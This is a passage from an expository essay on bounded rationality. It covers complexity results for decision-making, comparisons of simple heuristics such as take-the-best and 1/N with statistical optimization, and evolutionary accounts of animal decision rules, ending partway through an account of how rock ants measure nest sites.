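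### What a hardness result establishes

Complexity theorists study how the number of steps in a calculation grows with the size of the problem. The table compares two methods on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. For a problem of size n, one method takes n² steps and the other takes 2ⁿ.

| Size of problem (n) | Time for n² steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 millionth of a second | 1 second |
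| 60 | 4 millionths of a second | 37 years |
| 90 | 8 millionths of a second | 39 billion years |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, theorists count a problem as feasible if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, is the traditional sign of an intractable problem.

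As far as anyone knows, many problems lie between these two. Suppose a conference organizer must put each of 60 speakers in the morning or the afternoon, and has a long list of requests about who should speak when. If someone hands her a timetable, she can quickly check whether it meets every request. Finding one that does may be much harder, since there are 2⁶⁰ possible timetables. The class NP consists of yes-or-no problems like this one, where a computer can quickly check a solution whenever the answer is yes. A problem is NP-hard if a quick general method for solving it would also provide a quick method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

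The class PSPACE includes all of NP and contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, so a quick method for any one of them would lead to quick methods for all the others.

Several calculations that formal decision theory requires belong to these hard classes. In 1990, Gregory Cooper showed that exact probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard. Such a network represents how some events make others more or less likely, as a falling barometer does with a storm. Suppose the organizer assigns each speaker to the morning or the afternoon by tossing a coin. The probability of meeting every request is above zero exactly when a suitable timetable exists, so a method that always calculated such probabilities quickly would also quickly determine whether there is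 one.

In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed that approximating these probabilities is also NP-hard. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that choosing the best plan over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete when the agent can't fully observe her situation.

These are worst-case results. Complexity theorists rate a method by the longest time it takes on any problem of a given size, so a whole class of problems can count as hard because of a few difficult cases. Pollock's puzzle belongs to the class that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis studied, yet it takes only a few lines of arithmetic to solve. Their theorem gives good reason to doubt that any quick method solves every problem in the class, but it doesn't show how often an agent will meet a hard one.

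### Checking beliefs for consistency

The same caution applies to Cherniak's example of the person who can't check 140 beliefs for consistency. A computer could check every pair of those beliefs instantly, but that wouldn't show that the whole set is consistent. Someone may believe that her keys are in the car or in her coat, that they are not in the car, and that they are not in her coat. Any two of these are consistent, but all three together are not.

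The supercomputer in that example takes so long because it tries every combination of true and false. If each belief is only that at least one of two things is true, such as "the shop is shut or the sign is wrong", a computer can check thousands of beliefs quickly with a better method. If beliefs can link three things, the problem is NP-hard. Cherniak's conclusion therefore holds only in a weaker form. Nobody knows a method that quickly checks every large set of beliefs, but many sets are easy to check.

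A defender of formal theory can keep complete consistency as an ideal that people ought to approach as closely as they can. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a reflective adult who checks more of her beliefs for consistency than a young child does and seems more rational for it. Experiments are needed to find out how close people can get. The encyclopedia suggests that if people turned out to be unable to check even twelve beliefs at once, rationality might not require them to.

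### Whether heuristics remove the difficulty

When psychologists find that their theory requires people to solve an intractable problem, they often add that people solve it with heuristics. In 2012, van Rooij, Wright and Wareham argued that this explains nothing. Suppose a theory says that people always find the option with the highest expected utility, but finding it is intractable in general. A quick rule can't find that option every time, so people who use the rule are solving some easier problem. Van Rooij and colleagues recommend that psychologists identify that problem and revise their theory of what people compute.

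Van Rooij and Kwisthout argue that calling the theory an as-if model doesn't help either. They examined the five most sensible meanings of "as if" and concluded that none avoids the problem. A billiards player who always made the best possible shot would need some way to find it, whether or not she used physics. If she makes a good shot most of the time, a quick rule may explain her success, but the theory that she finds the best shot is then false. A false theory can be good enough for an economist who only wants to predict how drivers will respond to a petrol tax, but not for a psychologist trying to explain how people think.

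She could instead propose that people come close to the best answer, but some approximations are also intractable, as Dagum and Luby showed for approximating probabilities.

Gigerenzer and his colleagues hold that the computations in a model of the mind must be tractable in the real world, and they cite the results of Cooper and of Dagum and Luby as reasons to reject models that rely on Bayesian networks. Their heuristics pass this test easily, since a person can apply most of them in seconds. But a quick rule may be a bad one, so they also need to explain how people come to have good rules and use each one in the right situation.

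### The search for good rules

Gigerenzer's usual explanation is that people have an adaptive toolbox, a collection of heuristics that evolution and learning have fitted to the environment. *Demons of Ecological Rationality* (Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2017) proved that finding such a toolbox is itself NP-hard. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019) simplified the proof and extended the result.

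In their model, an environment is a list of situations. In each situation some events occur and others don't, and some of the available actions are satisfactory. A heuristic checks events one at a time in a fixed order. Each check has an action attached, and the agent takes the action attached to the first check that succeeds, or a default action if none does. For example, a heuristic for lending money might be "If he has cheated before, refuse. If a friend vouches for him, agree. Otherwise refuse." A toolbox contains several heuristics and one more rule, of the same form, for choosing among them. Its ecological rationality is

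(number of situations in which it selects a satisfactory action) ÷ (total number of situations).

The problem is to find a toolbox that reaches a set minimum score within a size limit, which keeps the toolbox frugal. Rich and colleagues point out that the very large number of possible toolboxes does not by itself prove the search is hard, just as the number of states does not make Pollock's puzzle hard.

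The proof translates another NP-hard problem, dominating set, into a search for a toolbox. In an example of dominating set, a village council wants to appoint as few wardens as possible while ensuring that every house has a warden or is next to a house that has one. If five houses stand in a row, wardens in the second and fourth are enough.

A hypothetical animal can notice five signals, a to e, one for each house. Each of the first five situations in the table also matches a house, and in it the animal notices the signals for that house and the houses next to it. The animal should flee in those five situations and stay in the sixth, where there are no signals.

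| Situation | Signals | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b | Flee |
| 2 | a, b, c | Flee |
| 3 | b, c, d | Flee |
| 4 | c, d, e | Flee |
| 5 | d, e | Flee |
| 6 | None | Stay |

The rule "If b, flee. If d, flee. Otherwise stay" is right every time, and its two signals match the houses with wardens. Any rule that is right every time has to distinguish the sixth situation from each of the first five, so each of those five must contain at least one signal that the rule checks. The houses matching those signals are therefore a suitable set for the wardens.

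If the council had a quick method of finding short, accurate rules, it could use that method to choose its wardens. But with 100 houses joined by a tangle of paths, there are 17 trillion ways to choose ten wardens, and nobody knows a method that quickly finds the smallest suitable number in every village. Finding the rule is therefore as hard as solving the council's problem, even though using it takes only two checks.

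### What the theorems assume

Rich and colleagues assume, as most computer scientists do, that NP-hard problems have no quick general solution. On that assumption, they prove that for any minimum score above zero, no quick method can reliably find a toolbox that reaches it whenever the environment has one.

Finding a good enough toolbox remains NP-hard even when the searcher knows in advance that one exists. It is also NP-hard when the environment changes by only one event, situation or action at a time and the searcher starts with a toolbox that suited the previous environment. Limiting the environment to two actions, exactly one of which is satisfactory in each situation, does not make the general problem tractable either.

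In that last case, when there are two actions and exactly one is right each time, an agent can succeed in at least half of all situations by always taking the action that is right more often. She can identify that action by counting. The search can be hard only when she needs to do better than this rule.

An imperfect search may also come close. Suppose the animal meets the sixth situation five times as often as each of the others, so that always fleeing is right only half the time. It could learn by first picking the signal that occurs in the most dangerous situations, then the one that occurs in the most remaining dangerous situations. If it picks c and then b, its rule is "If c, flee. If b, flee. Otherwise stay", which fails only in situation 5 and is right nine times in ten. The theorems rule out a quick method that always reaches the required score, but they leave open how often a crude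 search will find a rule that is good enough in practice.

### Whether evolution can do the search

Many defenders of heuristics assume that evolution has already found good ones. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption for three theories of the mind: the adaptive toolbox, resource-rational analysis and massive modularity. In resource-rational analysis, people use the heuristics that best balance results against effort. Massive modularity is the view that the mind consists entirely of specialized parts, each of which uses only a small share of the available information. The researchers compared all three theories with an agent who maximizes expected utility.

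| How the agent chooses | Finding a suitable design | Running it |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive toolbox | Intractable | Tractable |
| Resource-rational heuristics | Intractable | Tractable |
| Specialized modules | Intractable | Tractable |
| Maximizing expected utility | Tractable | Intractable |

The program in the last row is short. It lists every action, works out each one's expected utility and takes the best, and it suits every environment. Little would have to evolve, but the animal would have an enormous amount to calculate. In the other three rows, many small parts have to evolve to fit the environment so that the animal has little to calculate.

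The comparison favors the maximizer because the model judges a design by the actions it selects and, except in the resource-rational case, doesn't penalize the time it takes to select them. An animal running the maximizer's program might starve before it finished. The program would score badly under bounded optimality, which judges a program by what happens when a real machine runs it. Rich and colleagues accept that other obstacles could have prevented such an agent from evolving. They claim only that the rival theories have not been shown to be better at explaining how a mind could choose well with limited computation.

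The result also depends on several modeling assumptions. The agent's perception is fixed, so evolution designs only how it chooses. A toolbox can use only a few of the features it perceives. In the modular design, there are at most a third as many modules as situations, because otherwise evolution could install a separate module for almost every situation, and the mind would be little more than a list of answers. The average quality of the actions has to reach some minimum, which can be very low.

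Rich and colleagues model evolution as a random process of mutation, reproduction and selection, which doesn't have to aim at a goal or avoid mistakes. They argue that a random search faces the same limits as other kinds of computation. They conclude that a good toolbox could have evolved by extraordinary luck, but that appealing to evolution doesn't explain it.

Evolution has had many animals and a long time to search, but this helps little when the number of trials grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ trials, a billion animals trying different designs at once can handle an n only 30 larger than one animal could, because 2³⁰ is about a billion. Continuing for a billion generations adds only another 30.

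### Friendly environments

A defender of heuristics can reply that animals have only had to adapt to real environments, not to every environment a mathematician can describe, and that real environments may have regularities that make good rules easy to find. Rich and colleagues think something like this is probably true. They suggest that the world must be "friendly" to minds, and perhaps to evolution as well, but they say this isn't yet an explanation, which would have to specify which regularities help. Their theorems rule out two obvious candidates by showing that neither the existence of a good toolbox nor slow change in the environment is enough.

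Limiting the whole toolbox to a few signals does help. With 100 signals available and two actions, there are only 316,800 possible rules that check two signals, so a computer could quickly test them all against past cases. There are about 10²⁶ rules that check ten. An agent can therefore find a good rule by trial and error if two signals are enough to choose well, but she will need some further regularity to guide the search if it takes ten.

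The same restriction makes exact calculation easier. If only two binary signals affect which action is best, and the agent knows which two, she can work out the expected utility of each action for all four combinations. Exact Bayesian inference is also quick when the network is a chain, in which each event directly affects only the next. A fair comparison would therefore use the same environment for exact calculation and heuristics, and include the work of finding the heuristic. It is misleading to compare the difficulty of exact calculation in the hardest environments with the ease of applying heuristics that happen to suit easy ones.

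Rich and colleagues guess that evolution has done only part of the work of finding good rules, and has left minds able to assemble their own ways of choosing as they go. Such a mind would still have to find good rules within a single lifetime, so it would depend even more than evolution does on an environment where good rules are easy to find.

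## Whether simple rules predict better or worse than full calculation

A mind that assembles its own rules has to learn them from experience, often from only a few cases. The argument that agents use such rules to save computation assumes that the rules predict almost as well as a full calculation. Psychologists and economists have tested this by comparing simple rules with statistical methods on real data. In several of these comparisons, the simple rule predicted better than the statistical methods.

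### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, studied take-the-best, a heuristic for judging which of two things ranks higher on some scale, such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. It uses cues, which are yes-or-no facts connected with size, such as whether a city has a football team in the top division. In pairs where only one city has such a team, that city is larger 87 per cent of the time, so the cue has a validity of 0.87.

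Someone using take-the-best follows these steps:

1. If she has heard of only one of the cities, she chooses it. If she has heard of neither, she guesses.
2. If she has heard of both, she recalls what she knows about them on the most valid cue.
3. If one city has the feature and, as far as she knows, the other doesn't, she chooses the city that has it and stops.
4. If the cue doesn't separate the cities, she moves to the next most valid cue. If she runs out of cues, she guesses.

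Suppose she is comparing Hamburg with Potsdam and has heard of both. The most valid cue is whether a city is the national capital, and neither is. The next is whether it has hosted a major exposition, which she doesn't know for either city. The third is whether it has a top-division football team. Hamburg has one and Potsdam doesn't, so she correctly chooses Hamburg without considering universities or railway lines. She would choose Hamburg even if all the remaining cues favoured Potsdam.

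Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the take-the-best heuristic on the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, using nine cues. They simulated people who had heard of anywhere from none to all of the cities and knew anywhere from none to all of the facts about those they had heard of. Each simulated person judged all 3,403 pairs. Take-the-best averaged 65.8 per cent correct and looked up about 6 of the 20 available facts for each pair. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method for weighting several cues, looked up all 20 and averaged 65.7 per cent. Counting each city's positive features scored 65.6 per cent, and weighting those features by validity scored 65.8.

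Two other competing methods, which also subtracted points for features a city lacked, scored only about 62 per cent. They sometimes chose a city the person had never heard of because she knew that the other city lacked many of the features. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein made both methods follow the first step of take-the-best, the gap disappeared, so their lower scores don't show whether weighing evidence is worthwhile.

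The contest also didn't test prediction, because regression calculated its weights from the populations of the same 83 cities that it then compared. Its score measured how well it fit known cases, but a person who wants to use a rule on unfamiliar cases needs to know how accurate it is on those.

### Contests on new cases

*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) describes a 1999 study in which Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested prediction methods on 20 real problems. These included predicting house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and school drop-out rates. Each problem had between 11 and 395 items and between 3 and 19 cues. Each method learned from a random half of the items and then compared pairs from the other half.

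| Method | Cues used per comparison | Correct on the half it learned from | Correct on the new half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Counting positive cues | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Checking cues in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fit its training items best, but its accuracy fell nine percentage points on new items, compared with four for take-the-best.

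One of the 20 problems was to say which of two American cities had more homeless people per million inhabitants. This table uses four of the 50 cities to show why so little information can be enough. A 1 means that a city has the feature associated with more homelessness, and the cues are ordered from most to least valid.

| | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
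| Homeless per million | 10,526 | 6,618 | 5,024 | 2,671 |
| Rent control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Few vacant homes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Warm climate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High unemployment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High poverty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Little public housing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Take-the-best decides four of the six pairs on rent control alone. It gets five pairs right, and its one mistake is to place New York above Chicago. Adding up each city's column gives Los Angeles 6, New York 5, Chicago 4 and New Orleans 3, which leads to the same six answers, including the mistake. In four of the pairs, one city has every feature the other has and at least one more, so any sensible way of weighing the cues will give the same answers for those pairs.

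Take-the-best, which chooses by the first cue that separates two options, can also match a weighted sum exactly, depending on the weights. If three yes-or-no cues have weights of 4, 2 and 1, each cue outweighs all the later ones combined, so the option favored by the first separating cue always has the larger total. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the second and third cues together outweigh the first, so take-the-best sometimes chooses the option with the smaller total.

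Gigerenzer and his colleagues call this fit between a heuristic and the structure of its environment ecological rationality. Only 4 of the 20 problems had weights like 4, 2 and 1, but Şimşek examined 51 natural environments in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* and found that several structures of this general kind are common. In other environments take-the-best is a poor choice. When there are a great many cues, for example, counting them tends to do better, because many weak cues can correct the errors of a few strong ones.

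Methods more powerful than regression have had mixed success against take-the-best. In 2003, Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with a neural network and three other methods on the German cities. Take-the-best was competitive until the methods had learned from more than 40 per cent of the cities, then did worse than the others. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, object that Chater's team scored the methods partly on cities they had already learned from, which rewards memorizing. When Henry Brighton repeated the comparison and scored the methods only on new cities, take-the-best predicted best at every sample size.

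However, Laura Martignon and Kathryn Laskey tested a Bayesian network that predicted better than take-the-best. The network estimated how the cues depend on one another. Averaged over 20 problems, its advantage was no more than about three percentage points, and it needed days of computing time.

### Bias and variance

A method can predict worse by using more of the evidence, because a method that learns from a small sample fits chance features of that sample along with the real pattern. A method that can fit more patterns also fits more of these chance features.

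Suppose the true average temperature on some date is 20 degrees, and two methods each estimate it from a small sample of past readings. For simplicity, suppose only two samples are possible and they are equally likely.

| | Estimate from sample 1 | Estimate from sample 2 | Average estimate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple method | 21 | 23 | 22 | (1 + 9) ÷ 2 = 5 |
| Flexible method | 17 | 23 | 20 | (9 + 9) ÷ 2 = 9 |

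A method's bias is the gap between its average estimate and the truth. The simple method has a bias of 2, and the flexible one has none. Its variance is the average squared distance of its estimates from their own average, which is 1 for the simple method and 9 for the flexible one. Statisticians have shown that

average squared error = bias² + variance + noise,

where noise is random variation that no method could predict. There is none in this example, so the simple method's error is 2² + 1 = 5 and the flexible method's is 0 + 9 = 9. The simple method is wrong on average and still more accurate.

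The simple method's advantage disappears with more data. If variance is inversely proportional to sample size, doubling the sample lowers the simple method's error to 4.5 (4 from bias and 0.5 from variance) and the flexible method's error to 4.5 as well. With any more data, the flexible method is better, because extra data reduce variance but not bias.

Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves of increasing complexity to random samples of 30 days from London's daily temperatures in 2000. More complex curves fitted the samples better, but a fairly simple one, a polynomial of degree 4, best predicted the temperatures on the other days.

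One possible explanation for the success of take-the-best is that it has less to estimate, because it ranks each cue by its own validity and ignores how the cues overlap. Searching more thoroughly for the best ranking can make predictions worse. Nine cues can be put in 362,880 orders. When researchers found the order that worked best on half of the German cities and applied it to the other half, it predicted less accurately than the simple ranking by validity.

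Ignoring overlap between cues can improve or worsen predictions. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best with a more laborious version that recalculates each cue's validity after allowing for the cues already checked. Take-the-best predicted better in an artificial environment where the cues overlapped heavily, but worse in one where they were unrelated. The cue weights in the second environment followed the pattern that suits take-the-best perfectly, so it had no bias. It did worse because its estimates varied more. A proof that a heuristic fits an environment therefore doesn't guarantee that it will predict well there after learning from a small sample.

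The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the formula holds when errors are scored by their squares, but breaks down when every mistake counts the same. Someone who has to say which of two cities is larger is either right or wrong. Suppose city A has 10,000 more inhabitants than city B, and a method estimates the difference at 2,000 from some samples and 4,000 from others. The method is badly biased, but it picks the right city every time. If its estimate were always −1,000, it would be wrong every time. If its estimate were instead −4,000 half the time and 2,000 the other half, its variance would be higher, but it would be right half the time. The idea that simple rules are less easily misled by small samples still applies to choices between cities, but adding squared bias to variance doesn't give the error rate for those choices.

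### Dividing money equally

Investors face the same difficulty when they decide how to divide their money among assets. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for a method of choosing the portfolio with the best balance of average return and risk. His method requires estimates of each asset's average return, how much that return varies, and how each pair of assets moves together. For 25 assets, that means 25 averages, 25 variances and 300 covariances. An investor using the 1/N rule estimates none of these and puts an equal share into each of the N assets. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, Markowitz used this rule for his own retirement savings.

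DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared the 1/N rule, which divides money equally among N assets, with 14 optimizing models on seven sets of financial data. In the tests that Gigerenzer and Brighton describe, each month the models estimated their parameters from the previous ten years of returns and chose a portfolio for the next month. No model was consistently better than equal division on any of the three measures: return relative to risk, the guaranteed return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio, and the amount of trading required.

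Estimation error can make an optimizer do worse than a simple rule. If two funds are equally good but one was luckier over the past ten years, the optimizer will put more money into the lucky one. The investor gains nothing in average return and carries more risk than if she had split her money equally.

DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data the optimizing models would need to beat equal division. With figures typical of the American stock market, they would need about 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and about twice that for 50. The second figure seems to be the source of Gigerenzer's claim that investors would have to wait "about five hundred years". Collins quotes this claim in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* and calls it a great story, but finds the research behind it messier.

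Part of the disagreement is about the choice of data. An article on the investment site Hedge Fund Alpha notes that DeMiguel and colleagues used portfolios of stocks as their assets and acknowledged that this favors equal division. Because a portfolio is already diversified, an investor loses less by dividing her money equally among portfolios than among individual stocks. The article also reports a 2012 argument by Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek that the results depend on how much the assets differ in average return and risk. If the assets are nearly alike, an optimizer can do little better than an equal split.

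Careful selection of datasets could also favour optimizing rules. Researchers have proposed many such rules that they claim beat 1/N. Li set out to test 13 of them on a large number of datasets, because anyone who uses only a few may happen to pick ones that suit a favourite method.

A different response is to estimate fewer numbers. *Mitigating estimation risk in asset allocation* recommends strategies that use a measure such as each asset's volatility and ignore how the assets move together. An investor with 25 assets then has to estimate 25 numbers, compared with 350 for the full method and none for equal division.

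### Whether free information can hurt

Gigerenzer and Brighton say the results of these contests challenge the classical definition of rational decision-making as weighing and adding all the available information. One authority they oppose is Good, who proved in 1967 that an ideal agent never lowers her expected payoff by looking at free information before she chooses.

The walker with the umbrella shows why. She expects 8 if she takes it and 7 if she leaves it, because she thinks the chance of rain is 30 per cent. Now suppose she can look at a free forecast. She thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it will predict rain, in which case rain is 60 per cent likely, and a 60 per cent chance that it will predict a dry day, in which case rain is 10 per cent likely. After a prediction of rain she takes the umbrella, for 8. After a prediction of dry weather she leaves it, for 0.9 × 10 = 9. Before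 looking, she can therefore expect

0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 9 = 8.6.

She can't expect less than 8, because taking the umbrella whatever the forecast is one of the policies open to her. In general, where e is what she might learn and a is an option,

Σ P(e) × max over a of EU(a given e) ≥ max over a of Σ P(e) × EU(a given e).

The left side is what she expects if she chooses after learning e, and the right side is what she expects if she chooses before.

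One result from the German cities looks like a counterexample, but the person in it loses information as well as gaining it. Someone who has heard of half the cities, and knows nothing else about them, can use recognition in about half of all pairs. Recognition is right 80 per cent of the time, and she guesses on the other pairs, so she scores 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 65 per cent. If she then hears the names of all the other cities, her score falls to 50 per cent, because she recognizes every city and can no longer tell which ones she knew before. Good's ideal agent would remember, and would still score 65 per cent.

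The methods that lost to take-the-best also fell short of ideal reasoning. Ordinary regression uses no prior beliefs about how much each cue should count. If a small sample happened to contain several cities with high unemployment and few homeless people, the regression result might imply that unemployment reduces homelessness. An ideal agent would combine the sample with what she already believed and would probably attribute the result to chance. *Rationality the Fast and Frugal Way*, a reply to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, goes further and argues that fast heuristics succeed only when they approximate rational norms.

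This defends expected utility as a standard, but it gives less help to someone choosing a method. Good's theorem is about what the agent expects by her own probabilities. If the walker is wrong about the forecast and rain follows half of its dry predictions, she will average only 5 when she leaves the umbrella at home. She would have done better to ignore the forecast and take the umbrella. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists exceptions to the theorem, including strategic situations, in which other people react to what an agent knows, and cases in which she can't give precise probabilities. An investor with no firm beliefs about 350 averages, variances and covariances is close to the second case.

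### Heuristics as extreme beliefs

In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) link heuristics to Bayesian methods. A Bayesian method starts with a prior, a set of beliefs held before seeing the data, and revises it as the data come in. The stronger the prior, the less the data change it. In an earlier summary of the work, they describe two Bayesian models based on versions of regression that constrain the estimated weights. They proved that as the priors become more extreme, the models' choices become the same as those of take-the-best and of tallying, which means counting the cues. With weak priors, the models behave much like ordinary regression.

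This places heuristics and full calculation at opposite ends of one scale, so a method in between might predict better. A simplified example shows how. Suppose the correct weight for one cue is 2 higher than for another, and an estimate of this difference from a small sample is right on average but has a variance of 4. We can use the estimate as it stands, ignore it and weight the cues equally, or halve it.

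| Use of the estimated difference | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| In full, as regression does | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Halved | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ignored, as tallying does | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Parpart and colleagues report that intermediate models did best in all their simulations. They conclude that giving information less weight is better than ignoring it, and that heuristics do well because their strong assumptions roughly match the environment, not because they are simple.

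This is a serious objection to the claim that ignoring information is the best way to handle uncertainty. However, an agent who uses an intermediate model has to decide how strong the prior should be. Halving the estimate was best in the example only because the true difference was 2 and the variance was 4. If the true difference had been zero, ignoring the estimate would have been best. The agent can test several strengths on past cases, but this takes data and effort, and with very few cases she may choose badly. A heuristic saves her that work by fixing the strength in advance.

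### An advantage that faster thinking would not remove

People often confuse the argument from estimation with the argument that thinking takes time and effort. *Fundamentally Flawed, or Fast and Frugal?*, a forum post that summarizes Gigerenzer and Goldstein's article, presents the article as showing how well the mind uses limited computing power. Gigerenzer and Brighton instead claim that a simple rule can predict better than full calculation even if thinking takes no time or effort.

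Where take-the-best predicts better than regression, its payoff (v in the earlier inequality) is higher than regression's (V), so it is the better choice even when deliberation subtracts nothing from either payoff.

Faster computers weaken the argument for simple rules that full calculation takes too much computation, but they do little to weaken the argument that limited data makes its estimates unreliable. An investor with a faster computer still has only ten years of returns. More data would help her, but it would add work for someone already struggling to process the data they have.

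The contests also don't test how people get from a prediction to a choice. Suppose a person is offered a bet that a city with a top-division football team is larger than one without, and she uses the cue's 87 per cent success rate as her probability of winning. If she would win $1 or lose $3, the bet is worth 0.87 × 1 − 0.13 × 3 = $0.48 on average. If she would win $1 or lose $10, it is worth −$0.43. Take-the-best picks the same city in both cases, so she also has to weigh the stakes to decide which bet to accept. She can do that by maximizing expected utility with a belief that she got from a heuristic.

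## What natural selection builds

The third step of the argument from cost is that natural selection favours procedures with the highest payoff after subtracting the cost of deciding. But selection acts on an animal's inherited tendency to respond in certain ways to certain situations, not on each choice separately. How many offspring the animal leaves depends on how well that tendency works over its whole life. Biologists call such a tendency a decision rule, whatever bodily process produces it.

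Suppose a species meets one kind of situation 95 per cent of the time and another kind the other 5 per cent, and two inherited rules compete.

| | Payoff in the common situation | Payoff in the rare situation | Cost of deciding | Average net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 9.1 |
| Exact rule | 10 | 8 | 1 | 8.9 |

Selection favours the simple rule. An experimenter who tests the animals only in the rare situation will see them earn 2 when they could have earned 8. Their rule will look like a mistake, although it is the better of the two.

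Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, give a similar explanation for some of animals' bad decisions. Several rules may work well in the environment where a species evolved, but some of them may do very badly in a new one, such as a laboratory. Selection can't favor one rule over another if they differ only in situations the animals never met.

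### The behavioural gambit

Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour affects survival and reproduction, often work out the best behaviour for a situation and predict that animals will adopt it. They usually leave open how the animals do this. The method assumes that an animal's psychological mechanisms don't prevent it from behaving optimally, an assumption that Fawcett, Hamblin and Giraldeau (2013) named the "behavioural gambit" in *Exposing the behavioral gambit*. Biologists had earlier made a "phenotypic gambit", assuming that genes don't limit which traits can evolve.

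Fawcett, Hamblin and Giraldeau object that evolution produces a mechanism over many generations, such as a way of learning, and the mechanism produces flexible behaviour within one animal's life. A mechanism that works well overall can still lead the animal to behave badly in a particular situation. They recommend that biologists treat selection as shaping the mechanism rather than the behaviour. McNamara and Houston (2009), in *Integrating function and mechanism*, had already argued that biologists should expect rules that do well on average in an animal's natural surroundings, not the best response to every circumstance.

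Probability matching is an example of behaviour that the gambit fails to predict. Suppose one lever gives food 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent of the time. An animal that always presses the first lever gets food on 70 per cent of its presses. According to *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, most animals instead press the first lever about 70 per cent of the time and the second about 30 per cent. They get food on only

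0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58,

or 58 per cent of presses. The paper mentions one possible explanation, that matching is a by-product of a learning mechanism that evolution has optimized for other purposes. For example, an animal that never pressed the second lever would not find out if that lever began to pay 90 per cent of the time.

In *Matching provides efficient decisions*, Kubanek (2024) simulated a related rule, under which an animal divides its behaviour among options in proportion to what each is worth. Simulated agents that followed the rule earned high or nearly optimal returns across a wide range of environments after evaluating the options only once. If natural environments resemble the simulated ones, an animal would gain little from a more elaborate method.

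One defence of the gambit is that learning will lead animals to the best behaviour anyway, so biologists can ignore how they learn. The biologist Calvin Harley argued that, when animals compete with each other, the learning rules favoured by selection must arrive at the evolutionarily stable strategy, which no rival strategy can displace once everyone uses it. *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* objects that Harley treated the rest of the population as a fixed background. Each animal's rivals are learning too, so the behaviour it has to adapt to keeps changing.

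The gambit has still helped biologists predict how animals behave in particular environments. Used this way, it is an as-if model like Friedman's model of a billiards player, and its successes don't show how animals decide.

### When the best choice for each animal is bad for its descendants

The third step also assumes that selection favours whatever gives an individual the highest average payoff. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* describes a population in which this can be false. Each animal chooses once in its life between two actions, and it inherits its probability of choosing one over the other.

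Suppose an animal can nest in a valley or on a plateau. A valley nest produces three offspring in a sunny year and none in a rainy one, because it floods. A plateau nest produces none in a sunny year, because it overheats, and three in a rainy one. Three years in four are sunny. The animal can expect 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 offspring in the valley and 0.75 on the plateau, so it would choose the valley if it maximized expected offspring. The next table shows how population size changes with different inherited tendencies.

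| Chance of nesting in the valley | Sunny year | Rainy year | After three sunny years and one rainy year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | × 3 | × 0 | Extinct |
| 75% | × 2.25 | × 0.75 | × 8.5 |
| 50% | × 1.5 | × 1.5 | × 5.1 |

If every animal maximizes its own expected number of offspring, they all choose the valley, and the first rainy year kills all the young. The best inherited tendency is to choose the valley 75 per cent of the time, which is probability matching again. A theorist can still describe this result as maximizing the expected logarithm of the population's yearly growth, but no animal needs to care about that quantity or calculate it.

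The example depends on every nest having the same weather. If each nest's weather were independent of the others', a large population would lose only about a quarter of its valley nests each year, and animals that always nested in the valley would leave the most descendants.

The model supports the third step in one respect, since selection will not favour more attention, memory or planning once a further increase would leave an animal with fewer offspring.

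### How an ant measures a room

Biologists have worked out in detail some of the rules animals use to make decisions. In 2000, Eamonn Mallon and Nigel Franks published experiments on how the rock ant *Leptothorax albipennis* judges the size of a possible nest, and in 2001 they and Mugford tested the method's accuracy. The ants are about 3 millimetres long and live in colonies of up to 500 workers, in flat, narrow cracks in rock. If something destroys their nest, scouts look for a new site large enough for the colony.

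*Embodied Heuristics* describes the scout's method:

1. It walks around the site on an irregular path for a fixed time of less than two minutes, leaving a scent trail.
2. It leaves the site and comes back.
3. It walks around again and registers how often it crosses its first trail. The more crossings there are, the smaller the site.

The method works because of a result in geometry that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Buffon. If two paths wander evenly over an area, the expected number of crossings is

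(2 × length of first path × length of second path) ÷ (π × area).

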